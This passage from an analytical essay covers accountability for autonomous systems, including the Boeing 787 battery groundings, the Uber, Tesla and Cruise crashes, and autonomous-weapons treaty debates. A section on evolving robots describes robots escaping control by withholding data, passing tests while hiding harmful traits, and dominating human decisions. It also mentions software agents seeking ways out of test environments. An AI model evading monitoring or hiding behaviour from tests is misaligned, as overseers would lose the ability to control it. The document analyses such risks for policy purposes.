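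According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, about 100 countries had asked for binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons endanger civilians, weaken accountability for unlawful killings and are already entering service. Human Rights Watch and its partners want rules in place before such weapons become entrenched in militaries. Simpson and Müller, who oppose a ban, similarly argued that a state can more easily give up a weapon it does not yet have than one its security has come to depend on.

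Opponents of new binding rules argue that existing law is adequate because it already applies to autonomous weapons and requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions. This is a fair reply to the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, since an army that cannot foresee a weapon's effects can hardly be taking such precautions. But a treaty could specify how predictable a weapon must be and who has to understand it before use, which the general duties do not. The argument is less relevant to the proposed ban on targeting people, which supporters want because it would go further than existing law. Enemy combatants are normally lawful targets, so opponents of that ban would have to argue that machines should be free to select them.

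The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so a few opponents can block what most want. Diplomats told InfoCom that some formal sessions in Geneva had already been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one through the UN General Assembly or among themselves, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and Israel have never joined that ban.

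## Containing an unexplained fault: the Boeing 787 battery and robots that evolve

Regulators sometimes let a dangerous machine back into use without knowing what went wrong. In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787 airliners within nine days, and authorities around the world grounded the 787. Airlines were flying it again by the end of April, although nobody had established why the batteries failed. Investigators still did not know when they finished their work in late 2014. The case involves no AI, and a battery makes no decisions, so it raises the question of safety but not Sparrow's question of who decided to kill.

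### Two failed batteries

A 787 carries two lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells in an aluminium case. The main battery provides backup power, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. On 7 January cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found flames at the auxiliary unit's battery. On 16 January the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 as it climbed over Japan. The crew smelled burning and landed at Takamatsu, where four people suffered minor injuries during the evacuation. The same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order that forbade further flights until operators modified the battery system in a way it approved.

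The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) concluded that a short circuit inside cell 5 or cell 6 of the Boston battery overheated that cell, and that the overheating spread to the others. Investigators could not find what caused the short circuit, partly because the heat had destroyed the evidence. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) on the Takamatsu failure concluded that it very likely began in cell 6. The report identified three possible causes: deposits of lithium metal, which form more readily in the cold; stray metal particles; and damage to the thin separator between the electrodes. Investigators could not determine which was responsible, or rule out other faults in design and manufacturing.

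The NTSB also visited the factory of GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, and found several problems that could plausibly have caused a failure. Welding threw off metal particles near open cells, flattening the wound electrodes by hand could leave wrinkles, and the company's inspection scans were too coarse to show such defects reliably. In a later test, a riveted joint inside a cell reached 315°F (157°C) as the battery repeatedly delivered its highest current. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought such heating was unlikely to explain the Takamatsu incident, because the main battery's peak current is only about a sixth of the other battery's.

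Investigators had more success explaining how the failure spread. In November 2013 the Japan Transport Safety Board drove a nail through cell 6 in each of three batteries to cause a short circuit. In two tests it grounded the battery case, as on the aircraft, and the overheating spread. All eight cells vented within 46 minutes in one of these tests. In the other test it left the ground wire off, and only cell 6 vented. With the wire in place, the swollen cell had touched a metal brace and completed a circuit, which carried up to 1,630 amperes and caused arcing.

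GS Yuasa had run a similar nail test in 2006 without a ground wire, and the damage had stayed in one cell. Boeing relied on that result when it assumed that a short circuit would never spread, and the FAA accepted the assumption. So the original design depended on containment, but nobody had tested it under realistic conditions.

The statistical evidence was no better. Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed, so the observed rate was nearly 400 times the estimate. Boeing had based its estimate on about 14,000 industrial cells from GS Yuasa with no recorded failures. With no failures in n hours, the highest failure rate consistent with the record is −ln(1 − C)/n, where C is the confidence level. This gives the 3/n that applied to the injury-free warehouse robots at 95% confidence,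 and about 0.9/n at the 60% used for the battery. The Japan Transport Safety Board criticised the choice of 60%, but using 95% would only have roughly tripled the estimate. Most of the error probably came from assuming that cells would fail as rarely in an aircraft as in industrial use.

### A box that works for any cause

The FAA approved Boeing's plan for a redesign on 12 March and the finished modifications on 19 April. On 22 April it issued an order that let operators fly the 787 again once they had installed the modifications. Ethiopian Airlines resumed 787 flights on 27 April, according to the aviation news service AIN (2014).

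Boeing's engineers tried to prevent cell failures by addressing whole groups of possible causes at once. They added drain holes in case moisture was to blame and locking nuts in case of loose connections. They also narrowed the voltage range to reduce electrical stress and made production tests stricter to catch manufacturing defects. To keep one failed cell from setting off its neighbours, they put more insulation between the cells and between each cell and the case. They sealed the battery in a steel enclosure with a titanium duct leading outside the aircraft. If the battery fails, the pressure bursts a disc and the hot gas escapes through the duct.

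The drain holes help only if moisture was the problem. The enclosure doesn't depend on knowing the cause, because every candidate cause ends with heat, gas and flammable liquid coming out of a battery of known size. Boeing could therefore test the enclosure by deliberately overheating a cell, without knowing what had overheated the cells in Boston and Takamatsu.

On 14 January 2014 a cell vented in the main battery of a 787 parked at Narita airport, near Tokyo. The other seven cells kept producing normal voltage, the enclosure held the liquid, and the gas left through the duct. The redesign had not stopped cells from failing, but this failure did far less damage than the earlier two. The fleet had suffered two failures in the 52,000 flight hours before the grounding and one in the roughly 200,000 since. With so few failures, the lower rate could be luck. The Narita incident is better evidence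 that the insulation and duct worked, although with only one failed cell it was a mild test of the enclosure.

An enclosure limits only the kinds of harm its designers anticipated. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that when a cell vented, a switch inside the battery tended to open and cut off its power, for reasons the board could not determine. The main battery supplies power in emergencies when other sources have failed, so the board asked the FAA to assess the effect of losing it in flight. The enclosures also did not protect against faults in the aircraft's other batteries. AeroInside's *ANA B788 near Takamatsu on Jan 16th 2013, battery problem* also describes a ground fire on an Ethiopian Airlines 787 in London, which began in the battery of an emergency locator transmitter. A poor seal let the flames reach the aircraft's structure.

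Neither board assigns blame, and American law bars lawyers from using an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages. Even so, the NTSB found that the Boston fire happened because Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA had not noticed this. It identified both organisations' mistakes without knowing what started the short circuit.

### Why the 737 MAX was different

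Regulators handled the Boeing 737 MAX differently. They grounded it in March 2019, after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia killed 346 people, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Investigators identified the main cause early. A false reading from a single sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the controls.

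A 787 can keep flying with a burnt-out battery sealed in a box, but Boeing could not have isolated this fault in the same way, because MCAS moved part of the tail that the 737 needs for controlled flight. A wrong command could endanger everyone on board within seconds. Two of Boeing's changes do contain the fault to some extent. They limit how often and how strongly the software can act, which gives some protection against a bad command whatever its cause. Engineers had to understand how MCAS had overpowered the pilots before they could choose those limits.

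The comparison is imperfect, because regulators knew what was wrong with the MAX and never had to decide whether to let it fly without an explanation. After 346 deaths, they would also have been more cautious in any case. But the two groundings suggest that containment can replace explanation only if all the possible causes lead to harm by a route that engineers can block, and blocking it leaves the rest of the machine able to do its job.

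### Robots that reproduce and evolve

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) discusses robots that reproduce and change from one generation to the next. Unlike a battery in a box, these robots might adapt to whatever contains them.

Each robot would have a digital specification, the equivalent of DNA. A computer would create a new specification by mixing those of two parents or randomly changing one parent's. 3D printers would make the offspring's body parts, and robot arms would assemble them with motors, sensors and batteries from a store. Robots that did their task well would get more chances to reproduce. Laboratories in Cambridge and Bristol had already automated parts of this process by 2021, and Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously within a decade. Such robots might suit mines, nuclear plants or other planets,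 where people cannot easily go to redesign a machine that works badly.

Eiben and colleagues call this second-order engineering, because people design the process that designs the robot. One of their examples is a robot that starts cutting up car tyres for the rubber. If this happened after forty generations, investigators could look up all the robot's ancestors and every mutation, since the specifications are digital. They would not find an engineer who had decided that it should cut tyres or chosen the body that lets it do so. Eiben and colleagues think it is unclear how far the designers of the process are responsible for what it produces several generations later. Johnson and Noorman's point about weapons also applies, since somebody would have decided to start the process and to let the robots out.

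Eiben and colleagues describe three risks. Multiplication means the robots become so numerous that they use up space, energy or raw materials, even if each one is harmless. Maladaptation means they evolve a harmful way of doing their task, because selection favours whatever works. The tyre-cutting robot is an example, and in the extreme case robots might injure people who get in their way. Domination means the robots become better than people at making decisions and come to arrange human lives, as a parent restricts a child. People would lose some of their autonomy even if nobody was physically hurt. The robots would not need human intelligence to be dangerous, since ants and wasps achieve a great deal through numbers and cooperation.

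The control most like the 787's steel enclosure is a central site where all reproduction takes place. Staff there could count the robots, limit how many are made, test each one before release, and stop reproduction with an off switch. If there were ten robots and every robot, including the new ones, made one copy a week, there would be 10,240 after ten weeks. If they could reproduce only at a site that makes two a day, there would be 150, however the robots had evolved.

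Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely, though conceivable, that robots would find a way to reproduce elsewhere. As a further safeguard, people could ration an ingredient that every robot needs. The researchers worry more about the people who control the switch. Robots with big eyes or appealing sounds might make their keepers fond of them and so leave more offspring. People might also come to see the robots as a form of life and question their own right to end it.

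The off switch also has no effect on robots already outside. It only stops new ones from being made, so an existing robot could still take a house apart. Testing new robots would help, but a robot that behaved well in the test hall and badly elsewhere would pass. Since only robots that pass could reproduce, the test would favour any trait that helped a robot pass, including a harmful one that stayed hidden.

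A second control is to simulate the robots' evolution and intervene before something dangerous appears. Eiben and colleagues admit that this is not yet possible, and that there may be fundamental limits to predicting how evolving robots will interact in a changing environment. They argue that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being exact. But forecasters can check their models against long records of similar weather, and no such record would exist for a new kind of robot.

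Designers could also give the robots values, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the central site. But mutation can change a robot's values, so Eiben and colleagues want somebody to check that every newborn robot still has the intended ones, which they say would require new technology. If the controller is a neural network, the staff might have to infer its values from tests.

Eiben and colleagues think a more realistic way for robots to escape control is to stop sharing data about what they are doing. A compulsory data recorder in each robot would partly solve this. The researchers expect that people would have to keep adjusting all these controls, as in an arms race, because the robots would keep changing.

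They argue that the controls together largely satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons. That seems generous, since their argument relies partly on predictions they say nobody can yet make. They concede that the tracing condition is not met, because nobody understands well enough how the evolution would unfold.

### What a recorder can trace

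*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes that every robot carry such a recorder. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what the robot's sensors detect and the relevant parts of its internal state. Investigators could then reconstruct the moments before an accident, as they can to some extent with the simpler crash recorders in cars. Winfield and Jirotka call the box "ethical" because they think people cannot establish who is accountable for an accident without first finding out what happened.

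The recorders on the two 787s gave investigators useful evidence, but it was incomplete and sometimes misleading. The voltage readings from Boston helped show that the failure began in a single cell, but the recorder held no temperatures or voltages for individual cells. Some channels kept repeating old values after their source had stopped sending valid ones, which delayed the NTSB's understanding of the data. At Takamatsu the recorder showed 11 volts for a main battery that may have been at zero. The Japan Transport Safety Board worked out that a defective circuit card had let current leak in from the other battery.

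Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a more ambitious system called TRACE, which logs what a robot detected and with which sensors, what it inferred, which actions it considered, why it chose one, and whether it carried that action out. In one example, the robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The log records an estimated collision risk of 0.70. It also records that the robot would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

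To test the system, Temel simulated 500 decisions by a warehouse robot, 100 in each of five situations, such as a pedestrian crossing its path or a forklift approaching. On average, 98.6% of the factors behind a decision had a documented link to sensor evidence. The test gives little support for using TRACE in a real warehouse, because no physical robot took part and the simulated robot makes ten decisions a second, so 500 decisions amount to only 50 seconds of driving. Temel also chose how often the sensors and the logging would fail, which largely determines the score, and estimated the scores of rival methods without running them. Temel reports that the log was complete enough to reconstruct 98.1% of decisions, but also counts 23 failures in 500, which would make the figure 95.4%.

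Even a perfect score would leave the network's part of the mechanism untraced. In the warehouse accident, a TRACE log would have shown how the label "loose packaging" led the robot to keep going, but not why the network had applied that label to a crouching woman. A recorder mainly traces events, and TRACE adds the reasoning that engineers have built around the network.

Storage is a problem too. Temel calculates that full logs for 100,000 robots, kept for six months, would take up more than 30 petabytes, or 30 million gigabytes. The proposed solution is to keep only summaries of routine decisions after the first day. The full log would then be gone if a decision that had looked routine turned out weeks later to have hurt someone.

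### Knowing the worst outcome

Containment, unlike a recorder, has to work during an accident. After the Boston fire, the NTSB recommended a test in which engineers force one cell to overheat under the conditions that produce the most severe outcome, then show that the installation deals with all the hazardous effects. Engineers can run this test without knowing why a cell might overheat in service, but they do need to know what the most severe outcome is. That was feasible for the 787 because its battery has eight cells, which together store about 2.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity and contain a known quantity of flammable liquid.

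Evolving robots could probably meet the same standard in a laboratory. People would supply the motors and batteries, and could therefore limit how strong any robot might become. A locked hall built to withstand that strength would hold the robots whatever shape they evolved. Nobody would need to predict or explain the robots' behaviour before permitting the experiment there.

If the evolving robots were released, the worst outcome would depend on features that have not evolved yet, on how many robots there were, and on what they found outside, so nobody could stage it in advance or build an enclosure to contain it. On another planet there might be no people to harm, but the same robots in a mine would work near towns. Software agents that can search for a way out of their test environment raise a similar difficulty. Containment can justify permitting a machine whose behaviour is unexplained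 only if people know the worst it could do and can show that the harm would stay within a limit they accept.

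## Driverless cars: crash records, mileage statistics and permits

To find out whether driverless cars are safe in a city, companies eventually have to test them on public roads, among people who have not agreed to take part. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at about ten at night. According to Newsday (2023), hers was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle.

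### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the system failed. Uber gave investigators the data the system had recorded, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash moment by moment.

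| Seconds before impact | System's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
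| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car travelled at about 44 mph for most of this time and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The records traced the events completely, apart from a slight doubt about whether the car had begun to slow before Vasquez took over.

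Investigators could also trace much of the mechanism, because Uber's engineers had written rules for turning a label into a predicted path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object with no recorded movement. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

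Another rule used up most of the remaining time. When the system found that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. If the system could not avoid the collision after that second, it slowed the car gently instead of braking as hard as possible to soften the impact.

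Tempe police estimated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which means it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. It covered roughly 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking at the start of that interval might just have stopped it short of Herzberg, although brakes take a moment to reach full force.

The NTSB's investigation did not really explain why the system labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. In one passage, the NTSB attributed the failure to a design that did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. In its later analysis, it wrote that the system could identify such pedestrians but was not built to predict that they would cross. It said only of the wrong labels that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

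Uber's engineers could make the car safer without settling that question. They changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

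Uber also made Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking available during tests. It had previously switched this off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and because the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. A second braking system can limit the harm from a wrong label whatever caused the error, much as the steel enclosure around the 787's battery limits the harm from a battery failure.

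### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Footage from inside the car showed that Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on another phone and the show was merely playing on her own phone.

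The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision, while impaired by drugs, to cross where there was no crosswalk. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could have revealed distracted operators, but it rarely checked the footage.

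Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because such a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, long before the NTSB worked out what the software did.

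Several people had enough knowledge and control to prevent the death, so the case was closer to the problem of many hands than to the responsibility gap Matthias described. Prosecutors charged only the operator, whose failure was easiest to see on video, though she had no say over the one-second delay or the decision to leave her alone in the car. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system's designers.

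Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that most automated cars act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, rather than independently, so responsibility should be allocated among those people. He also argues that unpredictability is not in itself an excuse, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random can sensibly be held responsible for the harm it does. Uber was in a similar position, since it knew its system was unfinished and expected it to make mistakes.

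Companies have differed over whether to accept responsibility for crashes. Nyholm contrasts two crashes in 2016. When one of Google's cars hit a bus, Google admitted "some responsibility". When a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck and killed the man inside the car, Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. A jury rejected that defence in a later case.

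### Crash data that Tesla could not find

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked away to pick up a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

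The car had saved a file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, of what its cameras detected and what its software was planning. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car uploaded this file immediately after the crash, that Tesla's servers confirmed receiving it, and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. When the plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, Tesla searched its indexes, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it.

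In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, found the file within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents, along with proof that Tesla had received it. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) confirms that the data had been on Tesla's servers all along.

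The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the central copy. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, and its lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data deliberately, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the file.

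A video made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The video also showed the software planning a path straight through the parked truck. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. Both sides accepted this record but disagreed about who was responsible.

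In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable. It awarded $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. A jury can assess either claim without learning why the software planned a path through a truck. The plaintiffs had to trace the events and a faulty design decision, but they did not have to explain the rest of the mechanism.

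Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

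Uber gave the Tempe investigators a comprehensive set of data, which included much of what they needed. The cause of the Florida crash was equally traceable, but for five years tracing it depended on a company with a financial interest in the result. Even an innocent failure to find the file could have decided the case. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to the data, and that he could not extract it if a similar crash happened now. A rule requiring cars to record what they do is therefore of limited use to victims unless someone other than the manufacturer can read the records.

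### How many miles are enough

Even a thorough crash investigation cannot show how often crashes happen. For that, regulators need data from a great many miles of driving. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates how many miles are needed.

American drivers at the time were involved in crashes that killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven, or F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. Suppose a driverless fleet has covered n miles without a death. To claim with confidence C that its death rate is no higher than F, it needs

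n = −ln(1 − C)/F.

This is the formula used for injury-free warehouse robots, rearranged to solve for distance. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the distance n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That is the most favourable case. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

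Uber's record in Tempe shows how little can be learned from a shorter distance. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, before one of them killed Herzberg. Even if they had been ten times as deadly as ordinary drivers, they would have had a 94% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

The calculation also holds only if the chance of a death per mile stays the same, and software updates may change it. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would take more than two and a half years to reach 275 million miles, and the company would probably have updated its software many times by then. A regulator that counted all the miles would include some driven by software no longer in use. Restarting the count after each update would avoid this, but no fleet would then reach 275 million miles before its next update.

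Companies replay old situations in simulation to check that a new version does at least as well as the last. This is sensible, but it can miss a fault in a situation that nobody thought to simulate. Someone who understood the mechanism could better judge which of the earlier miles are still evidence of how the new version will drive. An update that only changes how a car parks, for example, should not affect how it responds to a pedestrian at 45 mph, but with a large neural network it can be hard to be sure that a change affects only what the engineers intended. Moving to a new city or onto motorways also raises the question of whether the earlier miles are still relevant, even if the software is unchanged.

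### What Waymo's record shows

Companies can get an answer sooner by counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues did this for Waymo, Google's sister company, in a peer-reviewed study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). The study covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Human driving would be expected to result in only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the study provides little evidence about deaths.

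Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. They had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but the confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were few such crashes.

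The researchers worked for Waymo, and some of their choices affected the size of the difference. For example, they raised the crash rate for human drivers because police never hear about many minor crashes. The correction is reasonable, but the result for minor injuries partly depends on it. The result for serious crashes depends on it less, because police usually hear about those.

Outsiders can check part of the safety record of driverless cars. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, so anyone can recount them, but the mileage figures come largely from Waymo. A 2024 study by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The human benchmark came from the insurer Swiss Re, which gives the study some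 independence, although Waymo employees co-wrote it.

A low average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which American drivers must not do while children are getting on or off. The school district in Austin reported that the cars kept doing this after Waymo updated the software to prevent it. A count of injuries would have missed these incidents because nobody was hurt, but people watching the buses noticed them.

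### Whether waiting costs lives

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them means more people die on the roads. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and that most of these deaths could be directly linked to human error. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how fast the cars spread and improved. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

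Most of that benefit comes from later years. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of American driving, they would save about 370 lives a year at the 2018 death rate. The total becomes large only because cars in the model improve as they gain experience on the road, so starting earlier makes them much safer sooner.

The model in RAND's later study assumes that a regulator can tell when cars are 10% safer than human drivers. By the method of the earlier study, however, showing this for deaths at 95% confidence would take about 22 billion miles of driving, during which the cars would be involved in about 220 deaths. A regulator applying the 10% rule would have to rely on injuries and simulations, or accept that some of the cars it permits may turn out to be worse than human drivers.

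Passengers choose to ride in driverless cars, but pedestrians such as Herzberg have not agreed to the risk and cannot avoid it. A defender of early permission can fairly reply that pedestrians never agreed to the risk from drunk or distracted drivers either, so keeping driverless cars off the road also imposes a risk without consent. Under Simpson and Müller's test for distributing risk, that reply succeeds if driverless cars make pedestrians safer too, but not if they protect passengers by endangering pedestrians.

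Waymo's figures suggest that pedestrians benefit from its cars, at least in the places where they have driven. The consent objection is stronger against early tests, when nobody knows the risk and most of the benefit will go to other people later. Uber's test in Tempe looks particularly hard to defend because Volvo's simulation suggests that the car would have been safer with its ordinary emergency braking switched on, and Uber could have gathered much the same experience with a second operator on board.

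Liability is similarly disputed. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court that the verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

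Nyholm discusses a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin not to hold manufacturers liable, to avoid deterring them from developing a technology that could save lives. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also think it unfair to blame an individual user whose car hits someone, because every other user took the same risk and was luckier. Users would instead share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Nyholm points out that many victims may still want someone punished. The proposal would also remove much of the pressure on a company to switch the emergency braking back on, unless a regulator applied that pressure.

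### What permits ask for

When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state did not require companies to apply for a permit. An executive order required only that someone, in the car or elsewhere, be able to direct it if necessary. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the plan before granting a permit. It did not recommend that companies explain how their software recognises objects.

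In October 2023 California used its existing permit system against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked and hit her, then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers later traced the second movement to a specific error. The system had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull out of traffic.

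On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. It said the cars were not safe for public operation, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and its testing posed an unreasonable risk. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play it in full over a bad internet connection and had not described the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal regulators about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

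California judged the companies on how their cars behaved and on whether it could trust what they told it. Cruise lost its permits over a fault that engineers could explain, and Waymo has kept its permits even though nobody can fully explain its neural networks.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the second of these a condition from the start. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. Companies can commit a crime by withholding or falsifying safety information, and official inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to bring the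 whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act names the responsible person in advance, so that person does not have to be traced. This is easier to accept for cars than for a minister's fleet of drones, because the company that takes responsibility also designs the system and can change it. The immunity for users of authorised systems would not have helped Vasquez, who was supervising a test of an unfinished one.

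UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. It requires them to record when the system is switched on or off and when it signals the driver to take over, so that investigators can establish whether the driver or the system was driving. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case, have their safety management audited, monitor their cars in use, and report problems.

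None of these regimes requires a company to explain why its network labels an object as it does. In a safety case for its car, Uber would not have had to explain why the system took Herzberg for a vehicle, but it would have had to state what the car would do if the label was wrong. A reviewer could then have asked why the car was designed to wait for one second.

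## Medical AI: accuracy without explanation

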